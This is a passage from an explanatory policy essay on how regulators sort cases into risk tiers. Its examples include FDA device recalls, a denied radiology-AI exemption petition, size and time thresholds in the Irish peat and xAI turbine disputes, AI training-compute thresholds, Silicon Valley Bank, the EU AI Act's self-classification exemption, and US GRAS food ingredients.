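| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

They also calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly devices in two groups are recalled, allowing for different lengths of time on sale. PMA devices had 2.74 times the hazard of a first recall and 7.30 times the hazard of a first Class I recall. The second figure is based on only 16 PMA devices, and its confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1.

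510(k) devices accounted for nearly all recalled devices because they outnumbered PMA devices by 91 to one. If both groups had been equally likely to be recalled, 510(k) devices would have made up 98.9% of recalled devices. They made up 97.3%, so a typical 510(k) device was much less likely to be recalled than a typical PMA device.

Some earlier studies found the reverse, with 510(k) devices up to 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues think several of these studies counted each PMA supplement, an approved change to an existing device, as a separate device. This would make PMA devices look far more numerous, and so safer, than they are.

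Neither figure shows how many recalls stricter review would have prevented. PMA devices are riskier to begin with, which is why they get a PMA, and they more often have follow-up studies that can reveal faults. If 40% of them would have been recalled within nine years under 510(k), PMA prevented a fifth of those recalls, but if 32% would have been recalled anyway, it prevented none. The observed recall rate would be 32% in both cases. Measuring the effect of PMA would require similar devices that went through different reviews, but the FDA sorts devices so that similar ones get the same review.

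The causes of recalls give a rough limit on what advance review could prevent. Kramer and colleagues report one analysis of recalls from 2005 to 2010 that attributed about half to design problems present before sale, 29% to manufacturing and 6% to labelling. A better review might catch a bad design, but it can hardly catch a fault that develops three years later. Full review is also not always thorough. Of 123 studies that supported approvals of cardiovascular devices from 2000 to 2007, 27% were randomised and 14% were blinded, though blinding is not always possible with a device.

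Devices in the full tier can drift too, because a company can change an approved device repeatedly through supplements, often with little or no clinical data. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that one extra supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the recalls, since devices that need many changes may be more prone to problems in the first place.

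The most recent study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), compares devices within the 510(k) tier. It followed 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 and found that 6.2% had been recalled, compared with 11.4% of all other 510(k) devices. But the rate varied by type, from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 10.8% for surgical mesh and 14.6% for implants and fixation devices. Lasers and similar equipment make up about half of the sample, which lowers the average.

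The implant figure is based on only six recalls among 41 devices. Still, the general pattern is plausible, since implants and other devices in long contact with open wounds tended to have higher recall rates. It suggests that class II is too broad to be a good guide to a particular device's risk. The study includes no PMA or exempt devices, so it can't show whether any of these types belongs in another tier.

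It also shows how different recalls can be, even though each adds one to the count. One example is the recall of a bone putty that could catch fire if a surgeon's cauterising tool touched it. Another is the recall of two laser consoles because the "DANGER" symbol was missing from their labels.

### The radiology AI petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes AI software for reading medical scans, asked the FDA to exempt four types of class II software in its own field from the 510(k) requirement. The four types detect possible disease on a scan, help diagnose it, do both, or flag urgent scans so that a doctor reads them sooner. They account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, according to the company's statement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

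Under the petition, a company with one earlier clearance could have sold new products of a related type without another submission. For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for triage software too, but a clearance for any of the other three types would have counted for all three. The 510(k) route compares a new device with an earlier one, and the petition would have replaced that comparison with a check that the company had obtained a clearance before.

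Harrison.ai argued that the existing route keeps useful tools from patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the refusal, the company says that doctors in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while American doctors work without it. The United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and the company estimates that AI does only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may go unread for a long time, and a cancer on it may be missed. These are avoidable harms if the review is unnecessary.

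Under the petition, the software would have stayed in class II, with the same special controls and the same rules on manufacturing quality, complaints and recalls. Companies would have had to monitor its performance after sale and supply it only to sites that trained their users. In effect, Harrison.ai was offering to replace review before sale with more evidence afterwards.

The law gave the FDA 180 days to respond, after which the petition would have counted as granted. The agency denied the petition on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. When it considers exempting a class II device type, it asks, among other things, whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it did damage, or whether such a change would add little risk. The petition said radiologists would notice because they look at the same images as the software. The agency answered that a patient's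 true condition is often unknown when the software gives its result, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may be unable to tell a real finding from a false alarm without a biopsy.

The FDA also rejected the idea that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product. Testing software that finds suspicious spots takes different methods from testing software that scores a spot a doctor has already found. The petition would have let each manufacturer judge how risky its product was and whether its monitoring plan was adequate, and given the FDA no way to evaluate that plan. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the FDA had no legal power to grant it.

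Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies submitting them already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as a sign that experience does not guarantee good testing, but Harrison.ai thought it suggested that the FDA's demands should be reconsidered, since even experienced companies never met them at the first attempt.

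The figure fits either reading because it doesn't show what happened during the holds. The reviews prevented harm if companies found and fixed software that missed tumours, but mostly caused delay if companies ran a larger study that confirmed the first. Harrison.ai points out that companies also respond by removing findings from their US products, and that the FDA doesn't systematically track this. These removals may protect patients from features that don't work, but they may also take away useful ones.

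Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (2026) wrote that a model trained on mammograms will not necessarily perform as well on lung nodules, and that failures of such software can go unnoticed because a missed finding looks just like a healthy scan. Unnoticed failures also weaken the offer to monitor after sale, since monitoring works only if somebody learns of the mistakes.

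The American College of Radiology (2026) did not ask the FDA to refuse the petition, but it warned that companies might seek an easy first clearance just to qualify for the exemption on harder products. It proposed that, if the FDA granted the petition, the earlier clearance should have to be for the same type of software and a similar kind of scan. A company's clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays would then not exempt its software for three-dimensional CT scans. These conditions would have restored much of the comparison that the petition removed, while still sparing companies a submission for products that closely resembled ones the FDA had already examined.

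The FDA pointed companies to an existing alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A company describes future software updates in advance, so officials know how far the product may drift before it changes. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission each time. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it does not address the main problem, the amount of evidence the FDA wants before a product that looks for many conditions at once can be sold.

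## Numerical thresholds as stand-ins for risk

Deciding whether one device resembles another takes judgement, and a company and its regulator can argue about it for months. Many regimes avoid the argument by using a numerical threshold. The railroad exclusion's ten-acre limit and the highway exclusion's $6 million limit both use an easily measured quantity as a proxy for risk.

A good proxy is cheap to measure and hard to dispute. Two surveyors will get almost the same area for a field, while two ecologists may disagree for years about how much the field matters to birds. Developers can find out their tier before they pay for a design, and an official under pressure to make an exception can point to the number. As the break-even rule implies, a crude limit can therefore be better than a more accurate judgement that costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

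A numerical threshold may not measure what makes a case dangerous. People may also adjust their activity or split it into smaller parts to stay below the threshold. Even if nobody is trying to avoid it, its link to risk may weaken over time.

How much people adjust to a threshold depends on what adjusting costs them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered several incentives to adjust in a January 2026 rule that limits gas turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. A turbine gets a looser limit for a whole hour if, for any part of that hour, it runs at full load on mostly a fuel other than natural gas. In the EPA's (2026) extreme example, a turbine burns 51% other fuel for one minute and pure natural gas for the other 59. Companies replied that operators generally have to cut power to switch fuels, so doing this would cost more than it saved, and the agency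 kept the limit. The EPA did act on a second incentive, which came from a rule that would have stopped developers from running efficient large turbines on their own while they finished the rest of a power station. Developers would have had a reason to buy less efficient turbines, which pollute more in the long run, so the agency put the efficient ones in a separate class.

### Fifty hectares of bog

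European Union law requires countries to assess projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects because of their nature, size or location. For some types of project, a country may set thresholds below which projects need no assessment. Ireland set several of these by size alone, including a threshold of 50 hectares for peat extraction.

The European Commission took Ireland to court over its limits and won. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), usually known as Commission v Ireland, found fault with the limits for two reasons, one of which was that a limit on area ignores a project's nature and location. Even a small dig can do serious damage if it is on a rare bog.

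The other reason was that the limits ignored cumulative effects and, as the environmental news site edie reported, would let developers avoid assessment by splitting projects. A company that wanted to dig 120 hectares of peat could apply for three sites of 40 hectares each, and no one would assess any of them. The bog would be damaged just as much if three unrelated neighbours each dug 40 hectares with no intention of avoiding the rule. A ban on deliberate splitting would apply only to the company.

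Ireland argued that sheep grazing was not intensive agriculture and that there was no evidence of significant harm from planting forests on peatland. According to The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment*, the court held that the Commission had to show only that the legislation was badly worded, not that it had damaged the environment. The case is therefore strong authority on how a country may write a threshold, but weak evidence of how much harm the Irish limits did.

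Countries could still use size limits after the ruling. Ireland's Department of Housing explains that they may combine thresholds with case-by-case examination, taking account of a project's characteristics, location and potential impact. In an answer published by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), a minister accepted that any project may need an assessment in some circumstances, regardless of type or scale. A small project therefore gets a quick check instead of an automatic exemption. This takes more work than reading an area off a map, but far less than assessing every project in full.

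### Turbines on trailers

The dispute over xAI's power supply depends on a time limit rather than a size limit. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. It has powered its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, partly with trailer-mounted gas turbines.

At the first site, in South Memphis, more than 30 turbines supplied power for over a year before xAI received a permit in July 2025 (Wittenberg, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, 2026). xAI had argued that it needed a permit only if the generators stayed for more than a year, and local health officials agreed (Wittenberg, *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, 2026). The officials treated generators as temporary if they stayed less than 364 days.

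The second site is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines there would also be exempt, because they were mobile and would run for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines in August. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that it had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by July, and had added them without telling the state in advance. The department said xAI did not have to give notice. When asked whether there was a limit on the number of turbines, the department said it was "evaluating the situation".

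The legal argument is about which part of the Clean Air Act applies. The act treats a power station as a stationary source, which may need permits before anyone builds or runs it. It treats a portable generator as a "nonroad engine", which needs no such permit because the manufacturer must build it to federal emission standards. A portable engine that stays in one place for less than a year can qualify as nonroad. xAI and the Mississippi regulator relied on this exemption.

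The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that later sued, said they had misread the exemption. Its lawyers argued that the exemption is meant for much smaller generators. They also cited the federal definition of a stationary turbine, which covers a turbine that is not self-propelled even if it is mounted on a vehicle, so on their reading a turbine delivered on a trailer is still stationary.

The EPA's January 2026 rule supports the NAACP on this point. Under the rule, turbines mounted on vehicles remain subject to the standards for stationary turbines, as they were before. The definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine covered by those standards, so these turbines cannot be nonroad engines. The agency considered exempting temporary turbines altogether but decided against it. Manufacturers of portable generators have to meet nonroad emission standards, but the EPA has never written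 any for turbines, so exempted turbines could have been "subject to no emission standards at all".

Under the same rule, temporary turbines count as stationary sources but face looser requirements. Small and medium turbines can stay at one location for up to 24 months with a fixed emission limit and much less testing. The EPA first proposed 12 months, then doubled it after companies said that might be too short. An operator cannot restart the 24-month period by replacing one temporary turbine with another or by moving a turbine to another part of the site. A turbine that stays too long loses its temporary status from the first day, so its owner can be liable for the whole period. This tier relaxes only a federal emission standard, and its turbines may still need a state permit.

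On March 10, 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines producing 1.2 gigawatts, but it was for a permanent plant, and the temporary turbines kept running without a permit. On July 30 the state ordered xAI to retire all 69 temporary turbines in stages. Their exemption had depended on staying less than 12 months, the limit that was supposed to make them temporary. The state let 13 of them exceed it, three by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. The last must stop by July 14, 2027.

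The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary on April 14. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that they claim at least 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The groups want pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that the law allowing such citizen suits was unconstitutional.

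On October 19, Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The department then filed its own claim, asking the court to declare that the department can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her ruling that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. According to Stan, the judge accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said the court was not bound by that view. The ruling rejects xAI's main defence and lets the case go ahead, but it does not decide whether xAI broke the law or owes anything.

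xAI's best argument is one of fairness, because it asked the regulator and got a clear answer. That may matter when a court sets a penalty. It has little bearing on the pollution, which is where the time limit fails as a proxy. A machine that soon leaves usually does little damage, but only if there are not many others beside it. By the NAACP's figures, the 27 turbines could emit an average of 63 tons a year each. A source normally counts as "major" for federal operating permits at 100 tons a year, so one such turbine would fall below that line, while all 27 together would exceed it 17 times over.

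Air regulators can already count units together if they have the same owner, are close together and depend on each other, as the law firm Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026) explains. Classifying data center turbines as nonroad engines removes them from the count, however many there are.

The exemption that xAI claimed may still become law. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that the EPA's air chief confirmed on March 31, 2026, that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators as mobile sources. The January rule already contains an exclusion that would take effect if the EPA adopted nonroad standards for portable turbines. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) notes that adopting those standards would need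 a separate rulemaking and that manufacturers would then have to certify their turbines. The standards would at least set a limit for each machine, but they would not address the concern commenters raised with the EPA about many temporary turbines running in one place.

### Training compute

Some AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for risk. Developers can estimate this number before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute is therefore a good first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but that it is a poor basis for deciding what precautions each one needs.

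The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That was near the top of the range for existing models when lawmakers agreed on the figure in 2023, since outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, which no publicly known model had then crossed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a 2025 law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses it.

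| Line | What the developer must do above it | What still applies below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models |
| California, 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | None of these duties for the model, though general law on liability and consumer protection still applies |

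Falling below the compute threshold matters more in California than in the EU, because a model just under California's 10^26 is outside the special rules, while one just under the EU's 10^25 is still in a lighter tier. The EU also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which applies regardless of a model's compute.

In 2025 the usual worry was that these thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Such forecasts assumed that developers would keep improving models largely by using more compute.

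The more serious problem in 2026 is that leading models can fall below the threshold. Anthropic (December 2026), in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts training the way the California law does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not "frontier models" under that law. The company would still be a frontier developer if it has trained one model above the threshold. It may choose to apply its safety framework to the smaller models, but the 10^26 rule does not require that.

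Better methods have done more than extra compute to improve models in recent years, according to Anthropic. Suppose these methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of four each year. A model that initially needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need 5 × 10^25 a year later, which is under the California line. After three years it would need about 3 × 10^24, which is under the EU line too. The model would be just as capable, and probably just as dangerous, as the one lawmakers meant to catch. An older, less efficient model would stay above both lines. A fixed threshold can therefore produce both more false exemptions and more needless reviews.

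Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model may then be more capable than its own training compute suggests. A model can also do better on hard problems if it works on them for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. The rules account for some of this. California counts the operations a developer uses to modify an earlier model, and the European Commission's guidelines count computing used to generate training data. Without such provisions, a developer could split one large training run into stages and count each separately.

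A figure for a model's compute is easier to dispute than an area of land. Anthropic said that public estimates of its models' compute had typically been too high. Outsiders cannot measure the figure themselves, so in practice the developer supplies it.

A compute threshold still works well for excluding thousands of trivial cases. Anthropic calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a student project that uses a millionth of the threshold is very unlikely to produce a leading model. But the threshold has become much less reliable for telling apart the models near the top, which is the distinction that matters most.

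### The bank that grew past its tier

Bank regulators have used size to approximate risk for much longer. A large bank can do more damage if it fails, so size is a useful guide to the loss, L, but a much weaker guide to p, the chance of failure.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest requirements to most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

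Silicon Valley Bank's parent company tripled in size, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The rules measured size as a four-quarter average and delayed some requirements further, so supervision lagged behind the bank's growth. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, many of them from technology companies that talked to one another. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

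The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, put managers and directors first among the causes of the bank's failure. It also blamed supervisors for being slow to see the problems and to make the bank fix them. It found that the 2019 rules and less assertive supervision had made matters worse. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced stress tests sooner, and a full liquidity requirement would have made it hold enough easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which might have forced it to act.

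Barr conceded that stricter rules might not have saved the bank. The withdrawals were far larger and faster than the liquidity requirement assumes, so a bank that met it could still have failed. The Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time focused on recessions with falling interest rates, but this bank was hurt by rising rates. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, denied that they contributed to the failure. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, called for an independent investigation because the Federal Reserve had in effect reviewed itself.

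The objections are strong against the claim that one asset limit caused the collapse, but weaker against the review's more modest finding that the lighter tier gave the bank fewer occasions when it had to confront its problems. Supervisors had found many of those problems anyway, which suggests that a heavier tier would have helped only if they had also acted on them.

In July 2023 US banking regulators proposed stricter capital rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. One part would have made these banks subtract unrealised losses on bonds they might sell from their capital. In September 2024 Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the regulators would drop most of the plan for banks below $250 billion but keep the part on unrealised losses. Bowman, who had opposed the original plan, succeeded him in 2025.

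### Repairing a threshold

Updating a threshold regularly is the obvious way to keep it current. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. When training compute grows fourfold a year, even a one-year delay leaves the number badly out of date.

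Updating a threshold also works only if someone knows which way to move it. Lowering the compute threshold each year to keep up with better methods would cover more and more ordinary models. Kumar and Manning suggested tying it to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of models above it roughly steady. But a leading model trained with much less compute than the largest would still fall below the threshold. Updates can also weaken a limit. Congress raised the banks' limit fivefold in 2018, and the EPA doubled the time limit for temporary turbines, in both cases after companies complained about the burden. Those complaints may have been justified, but exempt parties have far more reason to ask for a higher limit than anyone has to ask for a lower one.

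A rule with several criteria misses fewer risks than a rule with one, as long as the criteria measure the right things. Under the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules, a bank with more than $100 billion in assets moved to a stricter category if it also had at least $75 billion in any of several other measures, such as short-term funding from financial markets. Silicon Valley Bank stayed below these extra limits, which the rule-makers had based on warning signs from the previous crisis. None of the limits measured the bank's dependence on uninsured deposits or its exposure to interest rates.

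Adding a sensitive-location criterion to a size threshold catches more dangerous cases if meeting either one triggers review, but lets more through if a case must meet both. California requires a safety framework only from developers that pass both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. This spares small companies the expense but risks missing a small company with a dangerous model.

Counting related actions together is the best answer to splitting. It works well when one owner controls all the parts, as at Southaven, but much less well when the parts belong to unrelated neighbours on a bog. Developers may respond by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions to stay below the major-source line, and Frantz Ward says many data-centre developers do this. If the site keeps to the cap, it pollutes less, as in Kaplow's model of firms that shrink to stay exempt.

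Outsiders can object to splitting only if they can see the separate permits. The Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) says that data centres often obtain several minor permits that obscure their combined pollution, and that an EPA proposal would remove any federal requirement for public participation in such permits. The Sierra Club is campaigning against the proposal and gives no count of how often data centres split their permits, but less publicity would make splitting harder to detect.

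The last remedy is to let officials move individual cases from below the threshold into the stricter tier. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used fewer than 10^25 operations, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Of the four remedies, only this one can catch a danger that nobody thought of when writing the rule. It also loses some of the advantages of a numerical threshold, because developers below it can no longer be sure of staying in the lighter tier, and officials who can choose whom to designate are open to pressure.

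A power to designate does little if regulators do not use it. The Federal Reserve could have applied stricter standards to Silicon Valley Bank under the 2018 law, and it knew far more about the bank than most regulators know about exempt cases. Mississippi had less information because it did not require xAI to report new turbines as they arrived. If the state had required a short notice, xAI could have sent it with almost no effort, and the state would have known about the 19th turbine before the total reached 69.

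## Who assigns the tier and who checks it

Applicants usually know far more about a case than the regulator does. Mississippi regulators, for example, did not know how many turbines xAI had brought to Southaven. Similarly, an official may learn which safety tests a food company ran on a new sweetener, and which it skipped, only if the company says so.

The applicant also gains most from a low tier. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each 737 MAX if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training before flying it. A finding that the MAX differed enough from older 737s to require that training would therefore have cost Boeing more than $100 million. Such incentives can affect the tier even if nobody lies, because people tend to pick the rating their employer prefers when two are defensible.

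| Who assigns the tier | What the regulator learns | Could it audit a random sample? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | The facts of the case, mostly from the applicant | Yes | The FDA's classification of a new device type |
| The applicant, with notice | That the case exists and which exemption it claims | Yes, from the list of notices | Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act |
| The applicant, without notice | Often nothing, unless something goes wrong | No, because nobody has a list | US food ingredients |
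| The applicant's staff, acting for the regulator | Whatever the staff pass on | Yes, from the files | The Boeing 737 MAX |

Having the regulator assign the tier helps, but the regulator still relies heavily on what the applicant chooses to submit. Its staff also spend time on cases that turn out to be trivial.

### With notice: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for particular uses it lists in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market. Its duties include managing risks throughout the system's life, examining the training data for bias, testing the system before sale, and designing it to keep logs and let a person overrule it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full list.

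Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid these duties by deciding that its system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of each.

| Condition | A system that could qualify | A system that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scores or ranks the applications |
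| It improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Replaces the decision with a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions | Looks for inconsistencies after officials have finished their assessments | Works out criteria from old decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finds the relevant legal provisions for a benefits official | Recommends how to decide the case |

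All four conditions use the system's role in a decision as a proxy for risk, because a system that doesn't materially influence a decision is unlikely to do much harm through it. The role is probably a closer proxy for danger than training compute, but it is harder to measure, and the provider describes it. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and says that adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify.

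Once a condition applies, though, nobody has to assess the risk separately, and the system may be exempt even though some risk remains. One of the draft's examples is software that spots incomplete forms so they can be returned to the applicant, which could count as narrow and procedural. But if it wrongly returned thousands of visa applications because it misread unusual surnames, some people would miss a deadline without any official having made a decision about them.

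A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work or their reliability. A tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies might meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This rule probably does more than the narrow reading to keep dangerous systems out of the exempt tier, because software that scores job applicants or borrowers clearly evaluates them.

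The draft guidelines also require a provider to classify several modules as one system if they jointly influence a decision, even if each module would be exempt alone. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

Before putting a system on the market, a provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment, including which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

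### What the 2026 amendments changed

As part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed removing the registration requirement for systems that claim the exemption. The EU's two data protection bodies advised against this, arguing that it would encourage providers to claim exemptions they did not deserve (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the proposal was dropped during the legislative process.

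The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or give a "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, as they did under the original form reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the current form, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, they must still give the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition they rely on. A reader of the database can therefore see that a provider claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why.

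Even less information is public about policing and migration systems. Under the original act, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), providers register these systems in a section closed to the public, and their entries omit both the condition and the grounds. There are obvious reasons to keep police software confidential, but a wrong classification in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

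The amendments, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, also delayed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. Because of the delay, there is no record yet of how providers use Article 6(3). An early hint comes from appliedAI, a German institute that tried in 2023 to classify 106 business uses of AI under drafts of the act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not confidently place the other 40%. The later text and the guidelines should have settled some of the unclear cases, but a provider that is still unsure has a financial reason to choose the lower tier.

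A provider can also stay outside the high-risk rules by selling early. A system already on the market by December 2, 2027, is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided its maker doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. A similar rule kept old types of high-risk medical device on the lighter route, and both rules give makers a reason to keep old designs. But software usually needs frequent updates, so fewer products may stay exempt for long.

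### Without notice: food ingredients

In the United States, a company that wants to put a new additive in food normally needs the FDA's approval first. Since 1958 the law has made an exception for substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts. Congress was mainly thinking of familiar ingredients such as vinegar and salt, but the exception also covers new substances if there is enough scientific evidence.

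The company decides for itself whether its ingredient qualifies. It may send the FDA a notice explaining its reasons, and the agency replies that it has no questions if it finds no fault with them. The notice is voluntary, so a company can reach its conclusion privately and start selling. Nobody outside the company needs to know that the ingredient is in the food, which seems at odds with the legal requirement that it be *generally* recognised as safe.

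Nobody knows how often companies do this. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2011 that about 1,000 substances were in use based on safety decisions that companies had never reported to the FDA. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched company websites and trade material and identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale this way. The lower figure is better documented, but it includes only companies that left a public trace. The Environmental Working Group, another campaign organisation, counted 766 new food chemicals since 2000 and found that companies had petitioned for approval of only ten and used the GRAS route for the other 756. Companies did notify the FDA about many of those 756, so the count shows how rarely they seek full review, but not how often they leave the agency uninformed.

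The people making these judgements are seldom independent. In a 2013 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA from 1997 to 2012, a sample that leaves out companies that sent none. An employee of the manufacturer had made the safety decision in 22% of the notices, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer had made it in 13%. In the rest, an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant had made it.

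Voluntary notices also tend to come from the companies whose ingredients least need review. A company with strong evidence gains a letter to show customers, but weak evidence invites awkward questions, which is a good reason not to file. The Natural Resources Defense Council reported that the FDA rejected about one in five notices or prompted the company to withdraw them. If notices come mostly from companies with good evidence, the unreported ingredients could well do worse under review.

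In 2022, for example, the meal company Daily Harvest used tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, in a lentil dish. The FDA received 393 reports of illness, and 133 people went to hospital. The company identified tara flour as the likely cause, though the FDA did not confirm this. In 2024, about two years after people had eaten the flour, the agency concluded that there was too little evidence to call it generally recognised as safe.

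### The reform announced in 2025

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to look into ending this practice (NutraIngredients, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). On August 10, 2026, the agency proposed a rule that would for the first time require manufacturers to tell the FDA whenever they conclude that a use of a substance is GRAS (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, *From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Public comments are open until December 9, 2026, so the voluntary system is still in force.

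Under the proposal, companies would still classify their own food ingredients but would have to notify the FDA, which they don't have to do now. They could sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA reads it. If a company failed to notify, the FDA would consider that when choosing which substances to review after sale and when deciding whether to act against the company (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies with the most to hide may ignore a rule with no approval step and fairly mild consequences for not notifying. The rule would still make it much easier to see which companies had not notified, because their ingredients would appear on labels without a matching notice.

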